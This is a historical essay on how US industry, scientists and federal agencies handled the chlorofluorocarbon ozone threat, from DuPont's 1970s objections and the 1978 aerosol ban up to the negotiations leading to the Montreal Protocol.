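Industry representatives said that more than a million jobs might be associated with fluorocarbons. Only 4,000 of those jobs were in making the chemicals. The million also included people who sold refrigerators and air conditioners, and the task force did not expect any likely restriction to affect these sellers much.

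### The producers' arguments

In 1974 Raymond McCarthy of DuPont told Congress that the ozone theory was "purely speculative with no concrete evidence having been developed to support it", according to Multinational Monitor (1990). This was already an exaggeration, because laboratory measurements and air samples supported the theory, although nobody had observed the chlorine reactions in the stratosphere. Rowland defended using laboratory results to predict what would happen there. He told New Times that if an egg breaks when dropped from the laboratory roof, it is safe to assume that one dropped from the Empire State Building will break too.

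By 1976 DuPont had a better argument. Richard Ward, a research associate at the company, conceded in *The Future of Fluorocarbons* (1976) that some new data were compatible with the theory, including the rise of CFCs into the stratosphere and their breakdown there. He now objected to what the models left out, above all a compound called chlorine nitrate, which forms when chlorine monoxide meets nitrogen dioxide:

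ClO + NO₂ + M → ClONO₂ + M

Chlorine held in this compound cannot attack ozone until something releases it, so the reaction interrupts the catalytic chain. The National Academy of Sciences delayed its report, due around April 1976, to consider this serious objection. When the report appeared in September, the Academy's best estimate of the eventual ozone loss was still about 7 percent, and Resources gave the range as 2 to 20 percent.

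The producers also pointed out, correctly, that nobody had measured any loss of ozone. For a time the measurements even seemed to support them, since the IMOS task force reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had risen by 5 to 10 percent between 1955 and 1970. But the loss the theory predicted by then was too small to detect. Ward himself acknowledged that the ozone measurements did not refute the theory and only set an upper limit on the effect.

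Producers also argued that nature might supply far more chlorine than spray cans did. The task force acknowledged that the calculations would be open to question if scientists measured enough natural chlorine in the stratosphere to overwhelm the human contribution. Carbon tetrachloride, a solvent that also carries chlorine, was already in the air in significant amounts, and nobody knew how much of it was natural. But a natural source would not make CFCs harmless, because their chlorine would still add to the natural supply. Producers needed to show that the natural amount was enormous, and in 1975 they had no measurements that did so.

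### Research first

On 30 April 1975, Clark Coffman of DuPont's Freon division told a committee of the Nevada Assembly that it should wait before legislating. He said that the ozone layer could be reduced but nobody had proved it was happening, and that research would essentially settle the question by the end of 1977. He warned that a law passed in the meantime might have to be repealed. He also argued that federal action mattered more, because Nevada released only a sixteenth of 1 percent of the world's CFCs.

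The Nevada bill would not have taken effect until January 1980, two years after Coffman's own deadline for the research. The state could have passed it, waited for the results and repealed it if the theory had failed. Coffman was right that Nevada's share was small, but any small jurisdiction could use the same argument to do nothing. The argument was much weaker at the federal level, since he told the same committee that the United States accounted for half of world production.

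Ward later calculated that if governments put off action until 1978, CFCs from the whole world would destroy at most an extra 0.5 percent of the ozone. The loss would peak in the mid-1980s, and the ozone would then recover. American sprays would account for a loss of just over 0.1 percent, which he compared to moving about eight miles south.

The eight-mile figure makes the harm sound smaller than it would be across a whole population. By the IMOS task force's middle estimate, a lasting ozone loss of 0.5 percent would cause about 3,000 more skin cancers a year in the United States, about 1 percent of them fatal. Because the extra loss would be temporary, the real number would be lower. DuPont was broadly right that a short delay would do little harm. The Academy reached the same conclusion about a two-year delay, calculating that halving CFC use in 1979 instead of 1977 would never change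 the ozone loss by more than a sixth of 1 percent.

But a delay does little harm only if a decision follows it. Ward said the industry supported a bill in Congress that would have required a finding of probable harm before any restriction. That rule would have put the burden of proof on regulators, and each further postponement would have added to the loss.

Rowland replied that the safety of releasing CFCs was also only a hypothesis. Industry had released them for decades without showing that they were harmless. Ward's history of the early research supports him. Ward wrote that before June 1974, scientists had found that CFCs lasted a long time, that the reactions in smog did not destroy them, and that energetic ultraviolet light could break them apart and release chlorine. The industry expected this chlorine to turn into chloride and return harmlessly to the oceans. Its scientists therefore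 had most of Molina and Rowland's argument, but they had assumed the answer to its most important question, which was what happened to the chlorine.

### DuPont's pledge and the publicity campaign

Coffman also told the Nevada committee that DuPont would voluntarily withdraw its products if the studies showed that they harmed the ozone layer. DuPont made a similar promise to Congress and in newspaper advertisements. *Du Pont*, a critical case study of the company, quotes an advertisement from the New York Times of 30 June 1975, in which DuPont said "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if reputable evidence showed a health hazard from ozone depletion.

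This condition was stricter than the one Coffman had given in Nevada, at least as the committee's secretary summarised him. He had spoken of harm to ozone, while the advertisement also required harm to health. The promise may have been sincere in 1975, but it committed DuPont to very little. The company did not define reputable evidence or name any outsider who would judge it. In 1979 it was still pointing out that nobody had detected any depletion, and it did not announce a complete phase-out until 1988, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

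The producers did pay for research. Nineteen of them, from around the world, planned to spend $3.75 million to $5 million over three years through the Manufacturing Chemists Association. Ward put the amount for 1975 at more than $1.5 million. Related federal programmes came to about $14 million that year, although agencies had started much of that work for other reasons.

Skepticblog's *Reflections on another environmental debate* (2012) suggests that the companies hoped the grants would produce results against Molina and Rowland. They probably did. One of their aims was to find out whether chlorine might end up in stable, harmless compounds, though this was also an open scientific question. The programme also supported work on instruments to measure chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere, which the IMOS task force wanted too. Such measurements could confirm the theory as easily as refute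 it.

The publicity was less even-handed. In a full-page advertisement in 1975, DuPont argued that "before a valuable industry is hypothesized out of existence, more facts are needed", according to *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*, by the environmental campaign group EIA. EIA also says that an article in the trade magazine Aerosol Age implied that Rowland and Molina were Soviet agents. *Du Pont* reports that in July, about two weeks after the company promised to follow the evidence, a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman calling the theory "a science fiction tale" and "utter nonsense".

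The trade associations also hired Richard Scorer, a British professor of theoretical mechanics, who toured the United States to denounce the research. LitCharts' *Merchants of Doubt*, a study guide to a 2010 book by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, says that reporters publicly discredited him. The industry then blamed volcanoes, until a major eruption undercut that argument too. Skepticblog's account of Scorer's role relies on the same book, so it is not independent of the study guide's.

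### Johnson Wax breaks ranks

On 17 June 1975 Sam Johnson, the head of Johnson Wax (now SC Johnson), announced that his company had removed CFCs from its production lines that day. The company says it was the first to drop them from its aerosol products worldwide. It bought full-page advertisements to explain the decision and planned a label telling customers that its cans contained no fluorocarbons "claimed to harm the ozone layer". Other executives were furious. He liked to tell how one stood up at a meeting and shouted that Johnson would ruin the industry.

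This account comes from the company itself and presents its decision favorably. Johnson publicly took a position that the CFC producers opposed, but he was careful about the science. He said only that his scientists thought the theory might be possible as a hypothesis, and the label's wording, "claimed to harm", did not commit the company to the theory.

SC Johnson does not say how much CFC it had been using, but in the United States it was probably not much. Most household sprays already had other propellants. Household cleaners, waxes and room deodorants accounted for about 31 million pounds of propellant emissions in 1973, a small share of the total, and the company was one of many selling them. It could also stop using CFCs on the day of the announcement, so it must already have had other formulas ready for the products it kept. The costs it describes were mostly abroad. It left the aerosol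 business in several countries where it had no alternative, and gave up its antiperspirants in Britain, where it says it led the market.

Johnson also had a good commercial reason to speak up. Shoppers worried about ozone might avoid every spray can, including those without CFCs, and a label could help Johnson Wax keep those customers. The IMOS task force saw the same problem that month and recommended labels on CFC sprays, partly to avoid penalising companies that did not use CFCs.

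The announcement therefore probably mattered more as information for shoppers than as a cut in emissions. A well-known manufacturer had said that the concern was plausible and that people could have spray cans without CFCs. After that, it was harder to claim that regulation would destroy the aerosol business. Other brands also moved away from CFCs. CPSC's estimate of the share of cans containing CFCs in 1977 was below DuPont's earlier figure of 50 to 60 percent, though the two may not be strictly comparable.

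The change also brought customers to hydrocarbon suppliers and to the makers of pumps, sticks and roll-ons. SC Johnson says that propane and isobutane saved it millions of dollars. It gives no breakdown, but the claim is plausible, since the CPSC found lower prices for sprays without CFCs.

### What could replace the gas

No replacement matched CFCs in every respect.

| Replacement | Cost | Flammability | Spray quality |
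|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons such as propane and butane | Lower than CFCs | High | Close to that of CFCs |
| Compressed nitrogen or carbon dioxide | Low | None | Weakens as the can empties |
| Hand pumps | Often lower for the buyer | No propellant to burn | Less fine and even |
| Sticks and roll-ons | Often lower for the buyer | No propellant to burn | Not a spray |
| Fluorocarbons 22 and 142b | Uncertain in 1976 | 142b burns | DuPont was still testing it |

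Flammability was the most serious drawback, and it varied with the product. A water-based polish can contain some butane fairly safely, but hair spray contains a lot of alcohol, which also burns. CFCs kept such mixtures from catching fire. Consumer Reports described tests from 1969 in which some hair sprays did not burn and others burned like a torch, so people were already buying flammable hair sprays before anyone restricted CFCs.

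A substitute could also be hazardous. Some manufacturers had used vinyl chloride as a propellant until evidence appeared that it caused a rare liver cancer in factory workers. The producers had a fair point when they said CFCs were among the safest gases to have in a bathroom, at least for people who did not deliberately inhale them.

DuPont was meanwhile looking for a replacement it could sell itself. Ward's team worked on fluorocarbons that contain hydrogen, because the hydroxyl radical can attack them in the lower atmosphere:

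CHX₃ + OH → CX₃ + H₂O

Here X stands for chlorine or fluorine. Most of the gas would break down before reaching the stratosphere. By mid-1976 DuPont had made versions of all the major spray products with these compounds and was testing their shelf life. But Ward told cosmetics manufacturers that there was no good reason yet to give up CFC-11 and CFC-12.

Estimates of what DuPont spent on this work differ widely. Smith gives $3 million to $4 million a year, or at most $20 million over five years, while Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), gives $70 million for the second half of the 1970s. Even spending at the lower estimate suggests that the company thought a ban was a real possibility. Falkner also notes that CFCs were technically easy to replace in aerosols, which is probably why the industry gave up resisting there first.

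### Delay or scope

Industry delayed the federal ban only slightly, if at all. The ban began nine months after the date the IMOS task force had suggested. Coffman had asked legislators to wait for research that would end in late 1977, but federal agencies announced their plans in the autumn of 1976, within a month of an Academy report, even though the report had found little harm in waiting.

Government had its own reasons for being slow. The Natural Resources Defense Council petitioned CPSC for a ban in November 1974, and New Times reported that three months later the commission still did not know whether it had the authority to impose one. According to The Press' *Aerosol Sprays* (1975), the commission decided against restricting aerosols in June 1975, soon after the IMOS report, and told manufacturers to make safer valves. The commission granted the petition in November 1976. Lobbying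 may have encouraged this caution, but the commission's doubts about its authority and the wait for the Academy are enough to explain most of it.

Resistance seems to have worked better in the states. Many considered action, but only two enacted laws against selling CFC sprays. Nevada legislators heard from employers as well as DuPont. Capitol Packaging, which had 35 employees and filled 14 million units, said the bill would put it out of business. A narrower ban, on CFCs alone, might have spared the company if it could change propellants.

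Industry may also have influenced the scope of the federal rules. The IMOS task force had proposed restricting CFC-11 and CFC-12 to servicing existing cooling equipment and to uses that released none of the gas. That would have covered foam-making and perhaps new air conditioners, but the agencies banned only non-essential sprays. The task force had relied on industry representatives for information about refrigeration. The representatives said they knew of no suitable alternatives for most uses, and officials had too little independent knowledge to challenge them effectively.

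But the producers were not solely responsible for the narrow scope. Molina and Rowland had asked only for restrictions on sprays, and until late 1976 no federal agency had authority over foam or car air conditioners. The producers kept those markets and could still sell propellant overseas. Smith records that DuPont continued to supply foreign spray makers after the ban, although the American surplus helped push real list prices down by 20 percent.

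## From scientific assessment to the federal ban, 1975–1978

The companies that made CFCs asked the government to wait for more research, and for nearly two years it did. Federal agencies refused requests for a ban in the summer of 1975, and the Senate rejected a ban in August 1976. That October the agencies decided to prohibit most CFC sprays, although the scientific committee they had been waiting for advised them to hold off for up to two more years.

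### A petition and a task force

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) opened the federal case in November 1974, when it petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to ban CFC sprays. The commission's founding law required it to ban any product it found to pose an "unreasonable risk of injury". The law also let anyone request such a rule and gave the commission 120 days to answer, so a group of lawyers could make a federal agency take a position on stratospheric chemistry.

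According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975), Michael McElroy of Harvard predicted that if CFC use continued at its current rate, ozone would fall by 10 percent within fifteen years and skin cancer would rise by 20 percent. Donald Hunten, a physicist who had just chaired a five-member Academy panel on the question, called it "obvious" that companies should stop making the propellants. He said that even with a complete ban by 1978, ozone would be down 3 percent in 1990.

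The FDA saw early that several agencies would have to act together. In December 1974 it asked the Council on Environmental Quality, which advised the president, to choose one of them to lead. Instead, in January 1975, the council joined the Federal Council for Science and Technology in creating the Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere (IMOS). Seven cabinet departments took part, along with the CPSC, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), NASA and others.

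After five months the task force called CFC releases "a legitimate cause for concern". It said restrictions seemed necessary unless new evidence removed the concern, so doubt alone would not be a reason to leave CFCs unregulated. But it told the agencies to start writing rules only if the Academy, which had begun its own study in March, confirmed the assessment.

The IMOS task force explained why officials should not treat this hazard like food poisoning or an unguarded machine. People would suffer the harm decades after the emissions, so present public concern "may not always be an accurate measure" of how much risk was acceptable. Almost none of the people who enjoyed the sprays would be among those exposed a century later. Waiting until the damage could be measured would also allow more damage to occur. The task force urged great caution about poorly supported hypotheses, but thought a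 well-founded theory with reasonable experimental support might justify action before anyone had measured the harm.

This was an argument for officials to act without waiting for voters to demand it, though IMOS made it in a year when many shoppers were already giving up the sprays.

It was less clear which agency had the power to act. The Justice Department advised the task force in June 1975 that the Clean Air Act did not apply, because it covered only air the public has access to. But laws about products gave the agencies most of the power they needed. Courts had interpreted "food" to include a plate that could leach lead, so the department reasoned that the gas in a hair spray was legally a cosmetic, which the FDA could regulate. The EPA could regulate the gas in an insecticide, as it had in 1974 when it suspended indoor pesticides containing vinyl chloride. The CPSC could regulate household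 cleaners and even home refrigerators.

No agency had authority over the use of CFCs in car air conditioners, industrial cooling or foam-making. IMOS urged Congress to fill this gap by passing the pending Toxic Substances Control Act. Sprays were the largest source of CFC emissions, and the government could already regulate them in full.

### Refusals in Washington and laws in two states

NRDC also petitioned the FDA in July 1975. That month, the FDA asked manufacturers for information about propellants and told them it was seriously considering regulation. But it denied the petition because it thought the petition gave no basis for acting before the Academy had finished its assessment.

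CPSC published its own denial in August, about five months after the legal deadline. It called the available information "insufficient for the Commission to determine the correctness of the hypothesis of ozone depletion", as Hoffmann and Klauder record, and said it therefore could not find an unreasonable risk. The Justice Department had already confirmed the commission's authority over household sprays, so the formal reason for refusing was scientific.

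CPSC and the FDA had both taken part in IMOS, which had written two months earlier that nobody had seriously challenged the theory. Their refusals were still consistent with the IMOS timetable, which also depended on the Academy. NRDC lost both petitions, but they led the agencies to say publicly that they were waiting for the Academy's unfinished study. That made it harder for the agencies to refuse again if the Academy confirmed the theory.

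Oregon and Minnesota passed their own laws against selling CFC sprays. The two states had only about 3 percent of the country's population, so the direct effect on emissions was small. But a company that sold nationally had to either make a separate product for those two states or change its formula everywhere. More than two dozen other states were considering some kind of action, so some brands may have begun to find a single federal rule attractive.

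On 5 August 1976, the Senate considered an amendment to the Clean Air Act, proposed by Senator Bob Packwood of Oregon, that would have banned CFC sprays after 1 January 1978 unless EPA decided that the chemicals posed no significant risk. IMOS had suggested the January 1978 date. Unlike the bill that the producers supported, the amendment did not require regulators to find harm first. The Senate rejected it by 28 votes to 64, according to the League of Conservation Voters.

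Some of the 64 may have opposed regulation, and others may have wanted to wait for the Academy's findings, which came out less than six weeks later. A national election was three months away, and supporting the amendment would have been an easy way to satisfy worried voters, so the vote does not suggest that senators feared an alarmed public.

### The Academy's findings

The Academy released two reports on 13 September 1976. As *The 1976 Reports of the National Academy of Sciences* (1977) explains, the Panel on Atmospheric Chemistry wrote the first, on how CFCs affect ozone. Its parent body, the Committee on Impacts of Stratospheric Change, wrote the second, on the environmental effects.

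The committee's estimate of a 7 percent eventual ozone loss, with a range of 2 to 20 percent, assumed that emissions continued at the 1973 rate. The loss would grow by about 0.1 percent a year at first and reach 3.5 percent after 50 years. TIME's *Ozone Alert* reported that the full 7 percent would add about 200 cases a year of malignant melanoma, the most dangerous skin cancer, to the 8,400 that Americans already suffered. Less serious skin cancers would increase too. The committee could not say how large the effects on plants and animals would be.

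CFCs could also warm the climate by trapping heat that the earth radiates. The committee thought that even a warming of half a degree Celsius would probably have little effect on crops, except where farming was already marginal. It still wanted the government to review the climate evidence every three to five years and decide each time whether that evidence alone justified regulating CFCs.

The committee considered selective regulation "almost certain to be necessary at some time and to some degree of completeness". But it advised the government to postpone the decision for a year or two while scientists took more measurements. If an eventual ozone loss of more than a few percent was still a major possibility after that, it said, the government should regulate. The committee also wanted Congress to require labels on CFC sprays.

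The advice was easy to quote selectively. The League of Conservation Voters told its readers that the panel had recommended tough restrictions without setting a deadline, but did not mention that the panel had also recommended a delay. TIME wrote that the report set the stage for an eventual ban and that the delay made sense.

The National Research Council's *Halocarbons, Environmental Effects of Chlorofluoromethane Release* (1976) devotes much less space to the policy question than to the science. The chapter "Balancing Losses and Gains" is four pages long, while the report spends nineteen pages on expected changes in ozone and sixteen on health.

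### Why two years looked cheap

A simple formula helps to show why the committee was willing to wait. It is an illustration, much cruder than the models that the Academy used:

D(t) = 7% × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here D is the ozone loss after t years of constant emissions, and τ is a constant that determines how slowly the loss builds up. The Academy expected half of the eventual 7 percent after 50 years, which gives:

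1 − e^(−50/τ) = 1/2, so τ = 50 / ln 2 ≈ 72 years

The loss then begins at 7% / 72, or about 0.1 percent a year. This matches the Academy's initial rate, which the calculation did not use, so the formula describes the published numbers reasonably well.

| Years of constant emissions | Ozone loss |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% |
| 15 | 1.3% |
| 50 | 3.5% |
| 90 | 5.0% |
| 200 | 6.6% |

The formula also roughly matches the estimates of past damage. By 1975 industry had made 13.8 billion pounds of CFC-11 and CFC-12, about eight years of production at the 1973 rate. For eight years of emissions, the formula gives a loss of 0.7 percent, within the 0.5 to 1 percent that IMOS thought most likely. McElroy's forecast of 10 percent in fifteen years is far above the 1.3 percent in the table. He must have assumed that emissions would keep growing quickly, or that CFCs were much more destructive than the Academy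 later concluded.

The formula can also roughly reproduce the committee's comparison between halving CFC emissions in 1977 and halving them in 1979. The only difference is that half of the world's emissions continue for two more years. If that half continued forever, it would eventually cause a loss of 3.5 percent, so two years of it cause:

3.5% × (1 − e^(−2/72)) ≈ 0.1%

This extra loss would then fade as the extra gas broke down. The committee put the maximum extra loss at one-sixth of 1 percent. *Resources* estimated that this would cause perhaps fewer than five additional deaths a year, more than a century later. Even if the eventual loss were 20 percent, the formula would put the extra loss from the delay at only 0.3 percent.

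The formula leaves out the years that CFCs take to reach the stratosphere. Ozone on the curve starts to recover as soon as emissions stop, whereas IMOS expected it to keep falling for about a decade. Delaying action would still add little damage, but anyone who discovered the problem late would face more damage than the formula predicts.

The loss was still too small for anyone to observe. The Academy estimated it at about 0.5 percent so far, while IMOS thought a lasting fall would have to reach 5 percent before scientists could attribute it to human activity. According to the table, constant emissions would take about 90 years to cause a loss that large.

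Two more years of watching the ozone layer would therefore have settled nothing. The committee hoped for better measurements of the chemistry, in the laboratory and in the stratosphere. NASA was also preparing an assessment, promised for September 1977, that took the Academy's report as its starting point (Hudson, 1977, *Chlorofluoromethanes and the Stratosphere*).

After more research, the Academy's best estimate by 1980 was 16.5 percent, with a range of 5 to 28 percent, according to the European Commission (1980). The range was wider than before, but even its lower end exceeded the few percent that the committee had treated as grounds for regulation.

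### Why the agencies did not wait

IMOS praised the Academy's work and then told the agencies to start writing rules at once. It called this "not inconsistent" with the committee's advice, because the agencies could prepare restrictions while research continued.

On 12 October 1976 the EPA's administrator, Russell Train, announced that the government would phase out non-essential uses of CFCs. The FDA committed the same day to doing so for food, drugs and cosmetics. The agencies agreed that the science was still uncertain and that more studies would help, but they considered the existing evidence enough to show an unreasonable risk of long-term harm to living things and the climate. They saw no reason to accept that risk for the "negligible benefit" of sprays that were mainly conveniences.

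The committee found that a delay would do little harm, and the agencies found that people would lose little by giving up CFC sprays. These findings are compatible, but the two bodies differed over whether more research could change the decision. Under the committee's test, CFC sprays might have escaped regulation if the eventual ozone loss turned out to be only 2 percent. The agencies' reasoning implies that even a 2 percent loss would be too much to accept for a finer mist of deodorant. There is no point in postponing a decision to wait for more research if every plausible result leads to the same decision.

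Atmospheric chemists could estimate the loss of ozone and say how confident they were, but they had no special authority to decide how much ozone loss to accept for a convenience. That decision belonged to public officials. The agencies accepted the committee's science but rejected its policy advice.

The agencies had reason to start early because writing the rules took a long time, even after they had made up their minds. They issued the final order in March 1978, eighteen months after the Academy's report, and the first prohibition took effect that October. If they had waited until the autumn of 1978 to begin and then worked at the same speed, the ban would have started in late 1980. A critic could reasonably reply that they had no need to hurry, since by the committee's figures a two-year wait would do almost no harm, and it might spare companies from changing their products because of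 a theory that later failed. But that objection assumes that a decision would have followed promptly after the two years.

In practice, the government got most of the extra research time the committee wanted, because it could have changed or withdrawn its proposal if new results had refuted the theory. The agencies' choice had little effect on the ozone layer. American sprays were releasing about 300 million pounds of propellant a year by 1977, and by the illustrative formula, two more years at that rate would have added about 0.03 percent to the eventual loss. It mattered more that a decision postponed to 1978 would have had to survive another round of lobbying.

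In November 1976, CPSC reversed its earlier refusal, which it had based on being unable to find an unreasonable risk. It now said that CFC propellants appeared to pose such a risk and that no safety standard short of a ban would protect the public. In the fifteen months between the two decisions, the Academy had confirmed the theory and Congress had passed the Toxic Substances Control Act. The act gave EPA broad power over chemicals, so CPSC could leave the rule to EPA.

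EPA had already told pesticide makers in October that it would presume against CFC propellants when registering their products, unless they could show that a CFC was essential to safety or effectiveness. The FDA proposed a label warning that the gas "may harm the public health and environment by reducing ozone in the upper atmosphere", and the label became compulsory a year later.

### What the ban would cost

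The three agencies published their joint proposal in May 1977. According to CPSC, EPA estimated that the aerosol industry might lose $169 million to $267 million a year for four years. Consumers might save $58 million to $240 million a year, because sprays without CFCs were cheaper. If the extremes of both ranges are combined, the net effect could range from a cost of $209 million a year, or less than a dollar per American, to a gain of $71 million a year.

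EPA probably overestimated the savings. It seems to have counted the whole price difference as savings, because multiplying CPSC's estimate of 800 million to 1.2 billion CFC cans a year by the price difference of 8 to 19 cents gives about $64 million to $228 million, which is close to EPA's range. But these shoppers could already buy the cheaper products and had chosen not to, so at least some of them must have thought the CFC version was worth the extra money. EPA's figures therefore leave out the loss of convenience, which the agencies had judged negligible.

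The illustrative formula also gives a rough estimate of the benefit. American propellant emissions in 1977 equalled about 18 percent of world CFC production in 1973. Had they continued at that level indefinitely, they would have caused about 1.2 percentage points of the Academy's estimated 7 percent ozone loss. IMOS's middle estimate was 6,000 skin cancers a year in the United States for each percent of ozone lost, so the ban would eventually prevent about 7,000 a year there, few of them fatal. Other countries would benefit too. The figure could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction because the Academy's range for the ozone loss was so wide, but the cost was low enough that the ban looks worthwhile even near the bottom of the range.

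The agencies overstated how much the ban would reduce emissions. They said it would eliminate about 60 percent of American CFC emissions, which was roughly the propellants' share in 1973. But propellant emissions had since fallen by about 40 percent. If emissions from other uses had stayed the same, propellants by then accounted for about half of the total.

### What the rules prohibited

The ban took effect in three stages, so that companies could use up their stocks.

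| Date | What had to stop |
|---|---|
| 15 October 1978 | Making CFCs for use in most sprays |
| 15 December 1978 | Filling spray cans with CFCs |
| 15 April 1979 | Shipping CFC sprays between states |

Stores could still sell the cans they already had, and companies did not have to recall any. The FDA regulated about 85 percent of the products, mostly deodorants, antiperspirants, hair sprays and colognes. The EPA regulated the rest, including the household sprays that the CPSC had handed over.

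The ban covered all fully halogenated CFCs, meaning those with no hydrogen in the molecule, but only as propellants. The compounds containing hydrogen that DuPont was testing as replacements therefore remained legal. Regulators had also considered requiring only a warning label, banning every fluorocarbon propellant, or banning every use of CFCs. Another option was to ban only CFC-11 and CFC-12, but manufacturers could then have switched to other CFCs that also carried chlorine to the stratosphere.

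The agencies exempted sprays they thought needed a CFC. The 1977 proposal listed inhaled asthma drugs, contraceptive foams, a fixative for cancer tests, a warning device for mines, release agents for certain plastic moulds and some sprays against flying insects. When the ban began, EPA also mentioned sprays for cleaning electrical equipment and maintaining aircraft. Most of these had a medical, safety or industrial purpose. Hair spray did not qualify, though its users might have struggled to find a substitute that worked as well and did not burn. The test was partly technical, but officials also had to decide which purposes were important.

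The agencies had less success with other uses of CFCs. In May 1977 they said they would propose rules in 1978 for refrigerators, air conditioners and similar uses. By October 1978 EPA was saying only that it expected to decide in 1979 whether such rules were needed.

### Who brought about the decision

Scientists had the most obvious influence. Nobody would have proposed the ban without Molina and Rowland's theory, and the agencies used the Academy's study as their reason first to wait and then to act. But scientists who agreed on the chemistry still disagreed about what to do. Hunten called for an end to production in 1974, two years before the Academy's committee recommended waiting.

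The Academy's findings made a ban defensible, but governments abroad had the same science and reached different conclusions. The European Commission's *Fluorocarbons in the environment* (1977) cited the Academy's report as evidence that considerable uncertainty remained, and pointed out that the researchers who had confirmed Molina and Rowland's calculations used much the same data and similar models. Most European countries and Japan were more cautious about regulation than the United States, although Canada announced its own restrictions in December 1976 and Sweden passed a ban in January 1978.

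NRDC contributed by continuing to petition after its first two attempts failed. It and others sent CPSC two more petitions, and the commission granted a ban in response. The Academy's report would probably have prompted EPA and the FDA to act anyway, since they announced their plans five weeks before CPSC answered. The petitions probably mattered more for bringing the question before the agencies early, within months of the first publicity.

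Officials had more freedom than the scientists or the petitioners. The FDA asked for a coordinated response in 1974, when few people outside chemistry had examined the theory. IMOS drafted a plan that made regulation the expected outcome. The agencies carried it out despite the committee's advice to wait, and announced their decision only two months after the Senate rejected Packwood's amendment.

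The shrinking market made it easier for officials to call CFC sprays non-essential and left fewer companies with a reason to fight a ban. Shoppers had shown that they could manage without the sprays, and manufacturers had shown that they could sell something else. Officials did not mention this among the reasons they gave in October 1976, and they might have banned the sprays anyway, since IMOS had found in 1975 that substitutes for most of the products were already on sale.

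Market changes had also cut annual propellant emissions by about 211 million pounds between 1973 and 1977. By the same illustrative formula, a permanent cut of that size would prevent an eventual ozone loss of about 0.9 percentage points, compared with about 1.2 for the ban. But only the ban could make the earlier cut permanent, because without it companies could have gone back to CFCs as soon as public interest faded.

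## From the aerosol ban to the Montreal Protocol, 1979–1988

Federal agencies banned most CFC sprays in 1978 and expected to regulate CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam soon after. Nearly ten years passed before governments agreed to limit those uses in a treaty, the Montreal Protocol of September 1987. Experts and officials did most of the work that led to the treaty, and the public showed little interest in ozone for most of that time.

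### Why regulation stopped at spray cans

In October 1980 the EPA gave notice of a possible rule that would cap American CFC production at about its 1979 level and require companies to hold tradable permits. The agency never issued the rule. Ronald Reagan won the presidency that November after promising fewer regulations, and his first EPA administrator, Anne Gorsuch, regarded the ozone theory as unsettled. CFC makers and their customers had also formed a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the proposal.

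The change of president was only one obstacle. The previous administration had already missed its own 1978 date for proposing such rules. The remaining uses of CFCs were also harder to give up than sprays. A company that took CFCs out of hair spray usually saved money. Andersen and colleagues note that the alternatives were so much cheaper that Mexico's aerosol industry led its own conversion, with government support. For other uses, experts the EPA had assembled from five countries estimated in 1987 that the new chemicals would cost three to five times as much as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram.

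That price difference was small compared with the price of the equipment. A car air conditioner held roughly a kilogram of CFC-12, so the new gas would have added about $3 to $7 to the cost of a car. The larger expense was redesigning compressors, seals and lubricants for a gas that nobody yet made in quantity, and no manufacturer would save money by going first.

Shoppers could also do less about these uses. They could stop buying aerosol hair spray, but stores did not offer refrigerators without CFCs, and nobody buying a radio could tell which solvent had cleaned its circuit board.

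There is little sign of public pressure on the EPA in these years. A timeline by Andersen and colleagues, several of whom worked on ozone policy, lists boycotts in 1975 and no further public campaigns until 1986. The timeline may be incomplete, but the EPA also shelved its proposal without much public protest. According to Falkner, even the businesses that used CFCs mostly stayed out of the controversy until after the treaty. Many Americans may have thought the spray ban had solved the problem.

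### Smaller forecasts and a growing market

The Academy's estimates of eventual ozone loss changed a lot over these years. Each time, the Academy assumed that CFC emissions would stay at roughly their current rate.

| Academy report | Eventual ozone loss |
|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7% (range 2–20%) |
| 1979 | 16.5% (range 5–28%) |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

Most of the movement came from new laboratory measurements. In the late 1970s chemists found that a reaction that produces hydroxyl was much faster than they had thought:

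HO₂ + NO → OH + NO₂

More hydroxyl frees more chlorine from hydrogen chloride, so the forecast of ozone loss rose. Chemists then found that other reactions removed hydroxyl faster than they had assumed, and the forecast fell again.

The 1984 estimate barely met the committee's 1976 threshold for regulation, an eventual ozone loss of more than a few percent. The falling estimates made inaction easier to defend, but they cannot explain why the EPA's proposal stalled, because the new administration lost interest in it in 1981, when the Academy's most recent estimate was also its highest.

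The low estimate of 1984 offered limited reassurance because ozone losses could accelerate if emissions grew. That year Michael Prather, McElroy and Wofsy at Harvard calculated that losses would speed up sharply if chlorine in the stratosphere ever exceeded the nitrogen oxides that bind it. Constant emissions might never raise chlorine to that level, but world production of CFC-11 and CFC-12, which had fallen until 1982, was rising again as demand grew for refrigeration and especially for foam. Electronics firms were also buying much more CFC-113, a solvent.

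Total CFC output, counting CFC-113, had probably returned to its 1974 peak by about 1985. In 1987, output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 alone was within about 1 percent of its 1974 peak, according to the producers' pooled records. By then, growth in other uses and continued spraying abroad had cancelled the worldwide effect of the American boycott and ban.

### A lawsuit, an assessment and a treaty without limits

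In 1984 NRDC, which had petitioned for the spray ban, sued the EPA under a 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act that required the agency to regulate anything it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer and endanger health. NRDC argued that the EPA had in effect made that finding in its 1980 notice and was therefore breaking the law by doing nothing. In the settlement, the EPA agreed to propose a decision by May 1987 and make it final by November.

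The deadline, which came from a lawsuit by a small group of specialists, also gave American companies a reason to want international limits. Without a treaty, they might have to obey a national rule that their foreign competitors could ignore.

Meanwhile Robert Watson of NASA was organising a scientific assessment with the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), several other bodies and about 150 scientists from 11 countries. Their report, published in 1986, found that the amounts of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in the air had nearly doubled in ten years. The scientists expected that emissions at the 1980 rate would reduce ozone by about 9 percent on average by the second half of the twenty-first century. In the 1970s European officials had cited the American Academy's uncertainties as a reason to wait. Governments could less easily dismiss the 1986 report, because their own scientists had helped write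 it.

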